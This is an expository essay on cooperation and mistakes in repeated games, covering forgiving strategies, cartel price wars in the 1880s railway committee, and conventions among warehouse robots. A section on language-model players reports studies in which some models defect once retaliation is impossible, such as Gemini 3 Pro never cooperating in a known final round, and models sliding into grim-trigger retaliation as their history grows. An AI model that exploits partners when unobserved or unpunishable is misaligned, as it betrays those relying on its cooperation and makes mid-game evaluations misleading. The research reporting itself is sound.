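Both conditions assume a partner who wants to earn as much as possible. A broken or malicious partner may keep defecting anyway, and then win-stay, lose-shift loses 0.5 per round until the game ends. Tit-for-tat loses once and then defects, except when it makes a mistake.

Forgiving by a fixed rule is riskier than forgiving at random. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated mistakes. But *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out that a partner can exploit this predictability. In its example, a partner who defects every second round never triggers retaliation and earns an average payoff of 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for cooperating every round. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem by forgiving at random, although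 the paper notes that random rules are unpopular in public policy.

A population can also gradually lose its defenses against defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that when everyone plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer who always cooperates does better than the others because it avoids the long runs of retaliation that follow mistakes. Unconditional cooperators can then spread until defectors can easily exploit them.

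Imhof and colleagues calculated where this process leads in a large population in which mistakes are rare. Strategies that earn more reproduce more often, and occasional mutations bring back any that have died out. If the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat wins. Adding unconditional cooperation lets the defectors take over. If win-stay, lose-shift is also available, it prevails when b is more than 2c, but defectors do when b is less. Unconditional cooperators can't undermine win-stay, lose-shift, because a player using that strategy who defects against one of them by mistake earns 3 and keeps defecting.

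Tit-for-tat never wins when all four strategies compete, but it helps win-stay, lose-shift win. Without tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift wins only if b is above 3c, and this threshold can rise to about 3.6c if payoffs strongly affect reproduction. The threshold is high because win-stay, lose-shift does badly while defectors are common. A player equally likely to meet a defector or a win-stay, lose-shift player earns more from win-stay, lose-shift than from defecting only if b is above 3c. Tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors at lower values of b, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace tit-for-tat.

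Imhof and colleagues also ran numerical examples with generous tit-for-tat, and the results match the limit on generosity derived above. When mistakes are very rare, g must be below 1 − c/b, which is one third when b = 1.5c. At this benefit, the population played generous tit-for-tat 63% of the time with g = 1/10, but only 4% with g = 1/3 and 1% with g = 1/2. At b = 2c, where the limit is one half, the shares for the same values of g were 67%, 49% and 6%, respectively. Once b reached 2.5c, the population played win-stay, lose-shift over 92% of the time in every case.

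The success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the players moving simultaneously. If they take turns, the same strategy can prolong the effects of a mistake. Each player cooperates when the last two moves match and defects when they differ, so one mistaken defection starts the sequence defect, defect, cooperate, which repeats until another mistake happens to break it. In the simulations of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two such players earned 106.5 per game, about the same as two tit-for-tat players, while two unconditional cooperators earned 190.

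### How people handle mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated game for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. In the main experiments, a computer flipped each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own choice had been flipped but not whether their partner's had. About 71% of these games should contain at least one mistake.

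In the last four games of each session, players cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit b was 1.5c. At this benefit, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when b is 2c, 2.5c or 4c, and at those benefits players cooperated 49%, 61% and 59% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate at b = 4c.

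| Error rate | Overall cooperation | Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more tolerant when they knew a defection might be a mistake. At an error rate of 1/16 they cooperated about as much as they did without errors, but cooperation fell sharply at 1/8. Fudenberg and colleagues could not explain why players were slightly more forgiving at 1/16 than at 1/8.

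They found no sign that anyone played win-stay, lose-shift, even at b = 4c, where it is an equilibrium because b/c exceeds the 3.03 that the condition above requires at these error and continuation rates. They had suspected that people would find it counterintuitive to cooperate right after both sides had defected, as that strategy requires. The most common cooperative strategies included tit-for-two-tats, a version that waits for three defections, and lenient forms of grim trigger that give up only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. These findings come from fitting 20 candidate strategies to the players' choices, a method that may miss strategies used by fewer than 5% of people.

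Lenient grim trigger never forgives, but that mattered little in these games, which averaged eight rounds. At an error rate of 1/8, two ordinary grim trigger players would stop cooperating after about four rounds on average. If they waited for two bad rounds in a row before defecting, cooperation would last about 22 rounds on average, and if they waited for three, about 100. At ε = 0.01, waiting for two bad rounds raises the mean from 50 rounds to about 2,600. This leniency delays a permanent breakdown but doesn't prevent it, so a pair of agents could cooperate throughout a test of several hundred rounds and still be certain to stop eventually.

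### Language models as players

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both since superseded), to write complete strategies for the game. They requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each model with each style of prompt, and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the other player earned 0. In some tournaments, each action had a 10% chance of flipping.

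Without noise, cooperative strategies written from the basic prompt scored almost exactly 3 points per round against each other. With noise, ChatGPT-4o's strategies scored 2.62 and Claude's only 2.07. At the same noise level, two win-stay, lose-shift players would average 2.60 and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. Claude's cooperative strategies therefore did worse than tit-for-tat, the strategy best known for handling mistakes badly. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Claude's strategies scored 2.51 with noise, which suggests that much of their weakness came from how the prompt presented the task.

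Willis and colleagues also simulated evolution among 12 players, starting with four of each attitude. Aggressive strategies took over more often with noise than without it. For example, when Claude had revised its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over in 37% of runs with noise and 16% without. Willis and colleagues attribute this to noise making aggression harder to recognize. But chance alone would give aggressive strategies a third of the runs, and they won fewer than that in most of the noisy settings, so noise mainly reduced their disadvantage.

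In more recent experiments, language models choose each action themselves. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the models were shown, from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when shown two past rounds and 20.6% when shown 80, although most of the other models kept cooperating.

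Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections that stay in the prompt. One stray defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both encourages further defection for many rounds. To test this, they kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length. A long memory seems to push some models from something like tit-for-tat toward grim trigger. By contrast, the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment used their longer memories to check whether a defection was a one-off before punishing it.

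Asking the models to reason step by step often made the decline worse. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The researchers did not set an error rate, so their results show how cooperation declines with memory but not how it depends on ε.

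A model's tendency to defect can also change suddenly within a game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. A deviation rate measured in the middle of a game may therefore poorly predict the rate at the end. It is also unsafe to assume that a new version of a model will deviate at the same rate. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano, a small model two generations later, cooperated 1.5% of the time.

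Repair also depends on meeting the same partner again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting six language models to cooperate in social dilemmas. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed, even though players could see their new partners' past behavior. Binding contracts, and mediators that chose actions for the players, worked best.

### Risking only what cooperation has earned

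All the strategies above decide when to forgive by looking at recent actions. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, propose deciding by how much the player can afford to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee a certain payoff by always defecting, which is 0 per round in the example with b = 3. Anyone who cooperates risks earning less, so perfect safety rules out cooperation. Roman and colleagues therefore allow a small expected loss, k, below the guaranteed payoff, whatever the opponent does. They call this amount risk capital. (They write it as ε and call such a strategy ε-safe.)

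The player starts by risking at most k. In later rounds it can also risk whatever it has earned, in expectation, above the guaranteed payoff. Suppose two such players each start with k = 0.01. A player loses 1 by cooperating when its partner defects, so each can cooperate with probability 0.01 in the first round. Each loses 0.01 in expectation by cooperating and gains 0.03 from its partner's cooperation, so each now has 0.03 to risk. This amount triples every round, and both players cooperate fully from round six. Against a constant defector, the player loses 0.01 in expectation and then stops cooperating.

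This rapid growth requires each player to see the other's probability of cooperating, which Roman and colleagues assume in their model of a cooperative partner. Real agents usually see only actions. A partner who cooperates with probability 0.01 almost always defects in the first round, and a player judging by that action would conclude that its capital was gone. Starting with more capital makes this less likely but increases the possible loss.

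Once two players have built up capital, mistakes do little harm. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, each has earned about 200, while an accidental defection gives the victim 1 less than the guaranteed payoff, so the victim can ignore it. A player could also ignore deliberate defections, and a partner who turned hostile could then exploit it for about 200 rounds before the capital ran out. The guarantee would still hold, because the player's expected earnings over the whole game would be no more than 0.01 below what it could have earned by always defecting.

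The proposal therefore bounds the total loss but not the chance of a failure in any round. This is useful when gains can offset losses, as in trade. When a failure is absorbing, however, the rule can reduce safety. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 1,000 units. A player with capital of 1 may accept at most a 0.1% chance of it, but after enough successful cooperation to earn 100 units, the rule permits a 10% chance. The permitted risk grows with every safe round, even though past earnings cannot undo the disaster.

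## A railway cartel of the 1880s and the problem of misread signals

Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can see a defection, even if they can't tell whether it was a mistake. Competing firms often can't see the defection itself. When one of them sells at a secret discount, the others may notice only that business is slow, which can also happen for innocent reasons. If they retaliate whenever business is slow, they will sooner or later fight when nobody has given a discount.

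The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads, had this problem in the 1880s. Its three to five members carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) explain in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* that the committee set an official rate for grain and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. It could do this openly because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, which outlawed cartels, until 1890. The official rate averaged 24.6 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

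A railroad could post the official rate and still give a large shipper a private discount. The other members would lose traffic without seeing the discount. But their traffic also depended on the New York grain market and on Great Lakes ships, which offered a slower, cheaper route when the water was free of ice, so a week of low traffic was weak evidence of cheating.

### Price wars without cheating

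Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, built a model of such a cartel. Several firms sell the same good, and in every round each decides how much to produce. The market price depends on their total output and on random demand. A firm knows its own output and sees the price, but it sees neither demand nor what the others produce. The firms follow a simple rule:

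1. At first, everyone restricts output, which keeps the price high.
2. If the price falls below an agreed level, the trigger price, a price war begins in the next round.
3. During the war, each firm produces whatever earns it the most given the others' output. Economists call this Cournot competition. Prices and profits are lower than under the cartel.
4. After L rounds of war, whatever the price has done in the meantime, everyone restricts output again.

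A firm that overproduces in a cooperative round earns more at once, but it also makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger and start a war, which would hurt that firm too. If the trigger price and L are well chosen, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so no firm cheats. But weak demand can still push the price below the trigger, with a constant probability α > 0 in each cooperative round. A war is therefore certain to come eventually, and since cooperation resumes after every war, wars almost surely recur forever, even though the deviation rate is zero.

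Each firm in the model can work out that nobody has cheated and that the low price came from weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway because, as Green and Porter explain, if they overlooked low prices, nothing would deter cheating in the cooperative rounds. No firm can gain by sitting out a war that the others are fighting. This reasoning is less convincing for firms that can talk to each other, since they would all be better off if they agreed to skip the war. The railroads had a committee where they could have agreed to this, though the next threat of war would then have been harder to believe.

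To find the share of time the firms spend cooperating, consider one full cycle. Cooperation lasts 1/α rounds on average and the war that follows lasts L rounds, so the share is

(1/α)/(1/α + L) = 1/(1 + αL).

For α = 0.05 and L = 10, the firms cooperate for an average of 20 rounds between ten-round price wars, or 67% of the time. Green and Porter give an example with weekly rounds, α = 0.025 and ten-week wars, in which the firms cooperate 80% of the time. Even then, a cartel that starts the year cooperating has only a 27% chance of getting through 52 weeks without triggering a war.

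### How long a war has to be

Shorter wars would waste fewer rounds, but they would also deter less. Suppose that cheating in one round raises the chance of a war from α to β, and let M be the extra profit per round that a firm makes in peace compared with war. For very patient firms, Green and Porter's equations imply that cheating does not pay as long as the immediate gain is at most

M(β − α)L/(1 + αL).

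A war lasts L rounds. Without it, the firm would have been at peace for only a share 1/(1 + αL) of those rounds, so the war costs it LM/(1 + αL). Cheating raises the chance of a war from α to β. The table uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

| Length of war | Share of rounds spent cooperating | Largest gain from cheating that the war deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 80% | 0.6M |
| 10 rounds | 67% | 1.0M |
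| 20 rounds | 50% | 1.5M |
| 40 rounds | 33% | 2.0M |

If a firm can gain 0.9M by cheating once, the shortest war that deters it lasts nine rounds, and the cartel cooperates 69% of the time. Cutting the wars to five rounds would not raise that share to the 80% in the table, because the firms would start cheating, and a single persistent cheat would make low prices four times as frequent. No war, however long, can deter a gain above M(β − α)/α, which is 3M here, and as wars get longer, the share of time spent cooperating falls toward zero.

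The cartel could also lower the trigger price. Low demand alone would then cause fewer price wars, but more cheating would go unpunished, so each war might have to be longer. Another option is to restrict output less than a monopolist would, which Green and Porter note is the most profitable choice for a cartel of identical firms. Members give up some profit between wars, but they have less to gain from cheating, so the wars can be rarer or shorter.

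In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep a cartel together. Before this model, economists usually took a run of price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some concluded that regulators could leave such an industry alone.

### What the railway records show

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested this idea on weekly prices and tonnages from the Joint Executive Committee. He asked whether changes in demand and costs could explain the data alone, or whether the railroads had also switched between cooperative and competitive pricing. He rejected the explanation based only on demand and costs.

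Porter could treat the cartel's state in each week as unknown and estimate it from prices and quantities, so he did not have to rely on contemporary reports of when the cartel had broken down. Mariuzzo and Walsh compare his estimates with reports in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune*.

| Year | Weeks in the data | Weeks of cooperation, press reports | Weeks of cooperation, Porter's estimate |
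|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 (62%) | 246 (75%) |

The two records must differ on at least 57 weeks. According to a third source, a Senate report of 1893, the railroads kept to the recommended rate in about 77% of weeks, which is closer to Porter's count. Green and Porter chose the values in their example, α = 0.025 and ten-week wars, to be close to Porter's estimates for the railroads. Those values imply cooperation in 80% of weeks, which is near Porter's count but well above the one from the press.

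These figures show that pricing switched back and forth, but not why. Actual cheating followed by punishment could leave much the same record. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked for the causes of the price wars. He compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which the temptation to cheat is greatest when demand is high now but about to fall. He also constructed four signs that members might have taken as evidence of cheating, such as one railroad carrying an unusually large share of the traffic.

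According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison found little evidence that these warning signs set off wars, and better evidence that unexpected changes in demand did. Ellison himself writes that the estimates give "some support" to Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result with new data. They compared the grain prices New York traders had expected with the prices that followed, and found that large surprises preceded the breakdowns.

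If false alarms caused the price wars, one would expect the wars to follow surprises in demand rather than suspicious market shares. But that pattern doesn't show that the railroads were honest. If several of them gave discounts at once, no single railroad's share would have stood out.

Porter and Ellison disagree most about how much the cartel achieved in its cooperative weeks. Economists measure this with a number that is 0 when firms price at cost and 1 when they price like a monopolist. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Ellison gives Porter's figure for those weeks as 0.336, assuming that firms priced at cost during wars. That is about the level of Cournot competition among three firms, which fits the theory awkwardly because Green and Porter's firms compete that way during wars. Ellison's own figure is 0.85, close to full monopoly. He estimated that shippers responded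 more strongly to price than Porter had thought. Even a monopolist can add only a modest markup when customers are that responsive, so the same prices imply a much more successful cartel.

Other researchers attribute the cartel's price wars to causes other than misread signals. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, argue that full cooperation could not last until the Great Lakes opened, because the members could foresee losing traffic then. This may help explain the level of rates, but the lakes opened every spring, and Porter's estimates show no war in 1880 or 1883. *The JEC Revisited* argues that the railroads' heavy debts made them less able to keep an agreement. It compares them with a cartel of express companies in the same period, all of them creditors, which had no breakdowns. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only two cartels,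 in different businesses.

### When the players see different signals

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, which game theorists call public monitoring, so they always agree on whether a price war has started and when it should end. Under private monitoring, each player receives a separate signal, so one may conclude that a deviation has occurred while another sees nothing wrong.

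Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, studied the borderline case in which players almost always read events alike. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game with b = 3 and c = 1. After each round the players see either a good or a bad signal. Suppose, for illustration, that a good signal has probability 0.9 if both cooperated, 0.5 if one did and 0.25 if neither did. Under grim trigger, the first bad signal ends cooperation permanently. If both players always see the same signal and the discount factor is above 0.59, neither can gain by departing from this strategy.

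Suppose the two players' signals very occasionally differ. Player 1 sees a bad signal and begins to defect, but player 2 may have seen a good signal and still be cooperating, with a probability of, say, one in 1,000. If player 1 then sees a run of good signals, each is twice as likely if player 2 is cooperating as if player 2 is defecting, so each doubles the odds that player 2 is still cooperating. The odds are about even after ten good signals and 33 to 1 after fifteen. Eventually player 1 is confident enough of player 2's cooperation that returning to cooperation is worth more than defecting forever, as grim trigger requires. Grim trigger is then no longer an equilibrium, however rare the disagreements are.

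Grim trigger survives if good signals are more likely when both players defect than when only one does, because a run of them then convinces player 1 that player 2 is defecting too. But Mailath and Morris show that it may fail even then if player 1's signals are more detailed. If there are two kinds of good signal, and one is more likely when player 2 cooperates, a long run of that kind again persuades player 1 that player 2 never saw the bad signal.

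The damage may be small in practice, because runs of fifteen good signals after a defection are very rare in this example, and a player who stuck to grim trigger regardless would lose little on average. Mailath and Morris prove that after some histories, following the strategy is no longer in a player's interest, but they do not show that cooperation soon collapses.

Strategies with bounded memory avoid the problem because they use only the last few signals, so an old disagreement cannot affect what the players do now. Suppose two players read a signal differently once in 1,000 rounds. The chance that they have read every signal alike is 37% after 1,000 rounds, but the chance that they agree on the last ten is 99% at any time. Mailath and Morris prove that if players strictly prefer to follow a bounded-memory strategy when signals are public, it remains an equilibrium when signals are private,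 as long as disagreements are rare enough. They also show that nearly all other strategies with a finite number of states fail if the private signals are rich enough and the players do not randomize.

Green and Porter's wars have a fixed length, but they do not have bounded memory in this sense. If two firms disagree by one week about when a war began, they also disagree about when it ends. If the price stays low, they start their next wars a week apart and can remain out of step for as long as the low prices last. A single high price brings them back together if it comes in a week when one firm has returned to cooperation and the other is about to.

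Mailath and Morris cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, who found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, limiting symmetric strategies to bounded memory eliminates most of the payoffs players could otherwise achieve. Players may also be able to cooperate by randomizing in carefully chosen ways, or by telling each other what they have seen. The negative results apply to games without such communication, and Mailath and Morris take them as a reason to think public communication is important.

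### Groups too large for a price war

A cartel of five railroads could threaten a price war that hurt all its members. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show why that threat fails in large groups in their February working paper, *Repeated Games with Many Players*. If nobody ever makes a mistake, a single yes-or-no signal, such as an alarm that sounds whenever anyone defects, can support cooperation in a group of any size, because each player knows that defecting would set it off.

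If each player instead defects by accident with probability ε = 0.01, independently of the others, the alarm stays silent in 90% of rounds for a group of ten, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. In the largest group, the alarm sounds in almost every round whatever any one player does, so it gives no player a reason to cooperate. A less sensitive alarm, which sounds only after many defections, doesn't solve the problem, because one player's action would rarely decide whether the total reaches the threshold.

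Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the available information by the channel capacity C, the most that the signal can reveal about what the N players actually did. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, while a separate yes-or-no report on every player can carry N bits. They prove that in any equilibrium, the average amount a player could gain in a single round by deviating is at most

K√(δC/((1 − δ)N)),

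where K depends on the rate of mistakes and the size of the payoffs. Cooperation requires players to pass up such gains, so it is impossible if this limit is too low. With a fixed discount factor, a group ten times larger needs ten times as much information. The information needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of players, and this holds even if the signals are private.

Patience can make up for missing information, but collective punishments such as price wars require too much of it in large groups. If every punishment falls on the whole group, the number of rounds that players care about, roughly 1/(1 − δ), must grow exponentially with the size of the group. If the group fails a test fairly often, most punishments will be for chance mistakes, and one player's conduct will barely change the odds of failing. If the group almost never fails by chance, the test can be more sensitive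 to conduct in relative terms, but the probability that one player's action decides the result is exponentially small, so only an enormous punishment could deter anyone.

Punishing individuals works much better. Suppose every player has the same independent chance of being audited in each round, and the audit publicly reveals what that player did. The information then grows with the group, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is possible if patience grows somewhat faster than the logarithm of N. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, similarly monitors each producer's sales, and violators can face fines, searches and the loss of their syrup.

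The argument depends on players making mistakes independently. If a common cause leads all thousand members to make mistakes together in 1% of rounds, and they never make mistakes otherwise, the simple alarm works again, because in the other 99% of rounds it stays silent unless at least one member defects.

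## Conventions in a population, where several deviations must coincide

In Green and Porter's cartel, one week of low prices can start a price war. A convention in a large population, a pattern that each agent follows because the others do, is harder to upset. If the convention is to drive on the right, one driver who strays to the left doesn't change it. It changes only if enough agents deviate at about the same time. When agents deviate independently, the wait for this may be longer than any system will run. But a safe convention that lasts for centuries can be rare in the long run if an unsafe one lasts even longer.

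### Ten robots at a blind corner

Ten robots share a warehouse with a blind corner, where every robot meets each of the others once per round. A robot can either radio ahead and wait for a reply or drive without radioing, and it takes the same action in all nine of its meetings that round. The table shows the payoffs, with the row robot's listed first.

| | Other radios | Other drives |
|---|---|---|
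| Robot radios | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Robot drives | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A robot that radios to one that drives without radioing gets no reply and loses its turn. When two robots both drive, they collide once in 1,000 meetings. The owner bears the damage, which is not included in the robots' payoffs. If all ten robots intend to drive, a collision happens about every 23 rounds. If all ten intend to radio and each drives by mistake 1% of the time, two drivers rarely meet, and a collision happens about every 220,000 rounds.

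After each round, all the robots adopt whichever action earned more on average. Each then does the opposite with probability ε, independently of the others. If z robots radio, they earn 5(z − 1)/9 on average, while the others earn 3. When seven robots radio, they earn 3.33 on average, so everyone copies them, but when six do, they earn only 2.78. The population therefore abandons the safe convention when at least four robots drive by mistake in the same round, and the unsafe one when at least seven radio by mistake.

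This is a small version of a model that Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published in 1993. In a model that Peyton Young published the same year, agents instead respond to a sample of recent play. Both models favor the risk-dominant convention, the one whose action earns more against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here driving is risk-dominant because it earns 3 against such a partner, while radioing earns 2.5.

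### Two questions with different answers

With ε = 0.01, the probability that four or more robots drive by mistake in the same round is

C(10,4)ε⁴(1 − ε)⁶ + C(10,5)ε⁵(1 − ε)⁵ + … + ε¹⁰ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁶,

where C(10,4) = 210 is the number of ways to choose four robots out of ten. The safe convention therefore lasts 500,000 rounds on average, or nearly 1,400 years at one round a day. It has a 98% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

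The same sum starting from seven robots gives a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹² per round, so the unsafe convention lasts some 860 billion rounds on average. In the long run, the population alternates between the two conventions and spends only one round in 1.7 million under the safe one.

| Deviation rate ε | Mean life of safe convention | Mean life of unsafe convention | Long-run share of rounds under safe convention |
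|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78 rounds | 110,000 rounds | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.001 | 4.8 billion rounds | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ rounds | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Making the robots more reliable prolongs the safe convention but makes it rarer in the long run, because it prolongs the unsafe convention even more. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the safe convention lasts nearly 10,000 times as long and the unsafe one nearly ten million times as long. An owner whose robots already radio should welcome the greater reliability. An owner whose robots simply drive shouldn't wait for chance deviations to change the convention, but could reprogram seven robots in the same round.

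Game theorists usually study the long run in the limit of very rare mistakes. A convention is stochastically stable if its long-run share of rounds stays above zero as ε goes to zero. Miękisz (2019), in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, credits the idea to Dean Foster and Young and outlines the proof for the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model. In a large enough population, the risk-dominant convention's share approaches one because leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it. This holds even though that convention gives everyone a lower payoff, 3 instead of 5.

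### Radius and coradius

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) turns this counting into a general method that uses two measures. A convention's radius is the fewest deviations that can dislodge it, which makes it a kind of fault threshold. Its coradius is the fewest deviations that can bring the population to it from the worst starting point. In the warehouse, the safe convention has radius 4 and coradius 7, and the unsafe one has radius 7 and coradius 4.

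A convention whose radius exceeds its coradius prevails in the long run when mistakes are rare. The mean time to reach it grows no faster than ε raised to minus the coradius.

If a switch needs k independent deviations at once, the expected wait grows like ε^(−k). For ε = 0.01, the wait is on the order of 100 rounds for k = 1, a million for k = 3 and 10¹⁴ for k = 7. It also depends on the size of the population. Any of 210 groups of four robots can upset the safe convention, so the convention lasts about 500,000 rounds rather than 10⁸.

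The wait is much shorter if the population can settle in an intermediate state on the way. Suppose a switch takes four deviations, but the population reaches such a state after two. If each pair of deviations has probability ε², and the second pair is as likely to undo the first as to complete the switch, the mean wait is 3/ε². For ε = 0.01 that is 30,000 rounds, compared with about 100 million if all four had to coincide. Ellison's modified coradius corrects for these intermediate states.

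Levin and Loch-Temzelides (2025), in *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature*, apply this idea to plants that trade carbon for nutrients with soil fungi. In their model, the trade benefits plants only if enough of them take part. Plants repeatedly abandon and resume it over evolutionary time, even though nobody cheats and full participation is the best outcome for all. Most of these changes pass through partial participation. A reconstruction of the history of some 3,000 plant species shows the same pattern, with few direct jumps between full participation and none. Levin and Loch-Temzelides built their model to capture this pattern, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

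### Who meets whom

The robots' long-run behavior also depends on how they meet. Suppose each robot meets only one other robot per round, chosen at random, but the payoffs are the same and robots still copy the more successful action. When everyone drives, two robots that radio by mistake have a one in nine chance of meeting each other. If they do, they earn 5 each, everyone else earns 3, and the whole population copies them. The robots now leave the safe convention only if three of them drive by mistake and all three meet robots that radio.

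At ε = 0.01, the safe convention lasts about 13,000 rounds and the unsafe one about 2,000. The safe convention is far less durable than before, but it prevails in 87% of rounds. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that with random meetings like these, the convention with the higher payoff is stochastically stable in any large enough population.

Miękisz shows that this result depends on mistakes becoming rare before the population becomes large. In a version where one agent revises at a time, he fixes the mistake rate at a low level and lets the population grow. Lucky pairings then matter less and less, and the population again spends nearly all its time close to the risk-dominant convention. Knowing that a convention is stochastically stable is therefore little help in predicting the behavior of a thousand agents that each make a mistake 1% of the time, without a calculation for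 those numbers.

A more basic objection is that the long run may never arrive. If 100 robots all meet one another, 40 must drive by mistake in the same round to upset the safe convention, and at ε = 0.01 the mean wait is about 10⁵² rounds. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Ellison with pointing out in 1993 that switches can take "incredibly long", and Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, note that the problem gets worse as the population grows. At such a scale, the robots' starting point matters far more than which convention is stochastically stable.

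One reply is that real agents deal mostly with their neighbors. Suppose the 100 robots are in a ring, where each meets only the two next to it, and one robot at a time, chosen at random, reconsiders its action. A robot with one neighbor that drives and one that radios would average 2.5 by radioing, less than by driving, so it drives. If one robot drives by mistake while the rest radio, it goes back to radioing if it reconsiders before either neighbor does. But two times in three, a neighbor reconsiders first and starts driving too. Each of the two then has a neighbor that drives, so both keep driving, and the robots on either side of them switch to driving in turn.

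One mistake can therefore convert the whole ring. At ε = 0.01, a mistake that spreads occurs about once every 150 revisions. If a round is 100 revisions, the safe convention disappears within a few dozen rounds. It could return only if at least one robot in each of 50 neighboring pairs radioed by mistake.

Local interaction thus answers the objection, but in this warehouse it favors the unsafe convention. This depends on the payoffs. If driving earned 2 instead of 3, a robot with one neighbor that drives and one that radios would radio, and the safe convention would spread from a single mistake. When agents interact locally, an owner may gain more by making the unsafe action slightly less rewarding than by making mistakes rarer.

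### Mistakes that are not random

So far, every mistake has been equally likely. Hwang and Rey-Bellet study agents that are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it. They show that in large populations, for a broad class of coordination games, agents are most likely to leave a convention by making the same mistake one after another. In a large warehouse where everyone meets everyone, the first driver loses 2, and each later one loses less, until the loss reaches zero when 40% drive. Measured by the sum of such losses, the unsafe convention is 2.25 times as hard to leave as the safe one, compared with 1.5 times when all mistakes are equally likely.

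Other patterns of mistakes can defeat coordination altogether. Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026), in *On the Occupation Measure of Evolution Models with Vanishing Mutations*, describe two players who earn 2 and 1 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Each player responds to the other's last action, but one who earned less than the other experiments with probability ε, and one who earned at least as much experiments with only ε². When the actions match, one player is always worse off and soon tries something else. When they don't match, both earn nothing, so neither is worse off and both experiment rarely. They keep changing actions at the same moment and missing each other. As ε goes to zero, they spend almost all their time in this state. (Benaïm and colleagues attribute the result to more frequent experiments after a mismatch, but the rule they state implies the opposite.)

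The waiting times above shorten most when deviations have a common cause. Suppose the ten robots never make mistakes in normal conditions, but in 2% of rounds radio interference gives each of them an even chance of doing the opposite of what it intended. Each robot still deviates in 1% of rounds on average. But at least four of the ten now deviate in 83% of the rounds with interference, so the safe convention lasts about 60 rounds instead of 500,000.

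An engineer who tested one robot at a time would measure ε = 0.01 in both cases. The estimate ε^(−k) assumes that the k mistakes are independent, but a single common cause can produce them all at once. A larger population no longer helps either. With 100 robots and the same interference, 40 or more deviate in 98% of the bad rounds, and the safe convention lasts about 51 rounds.
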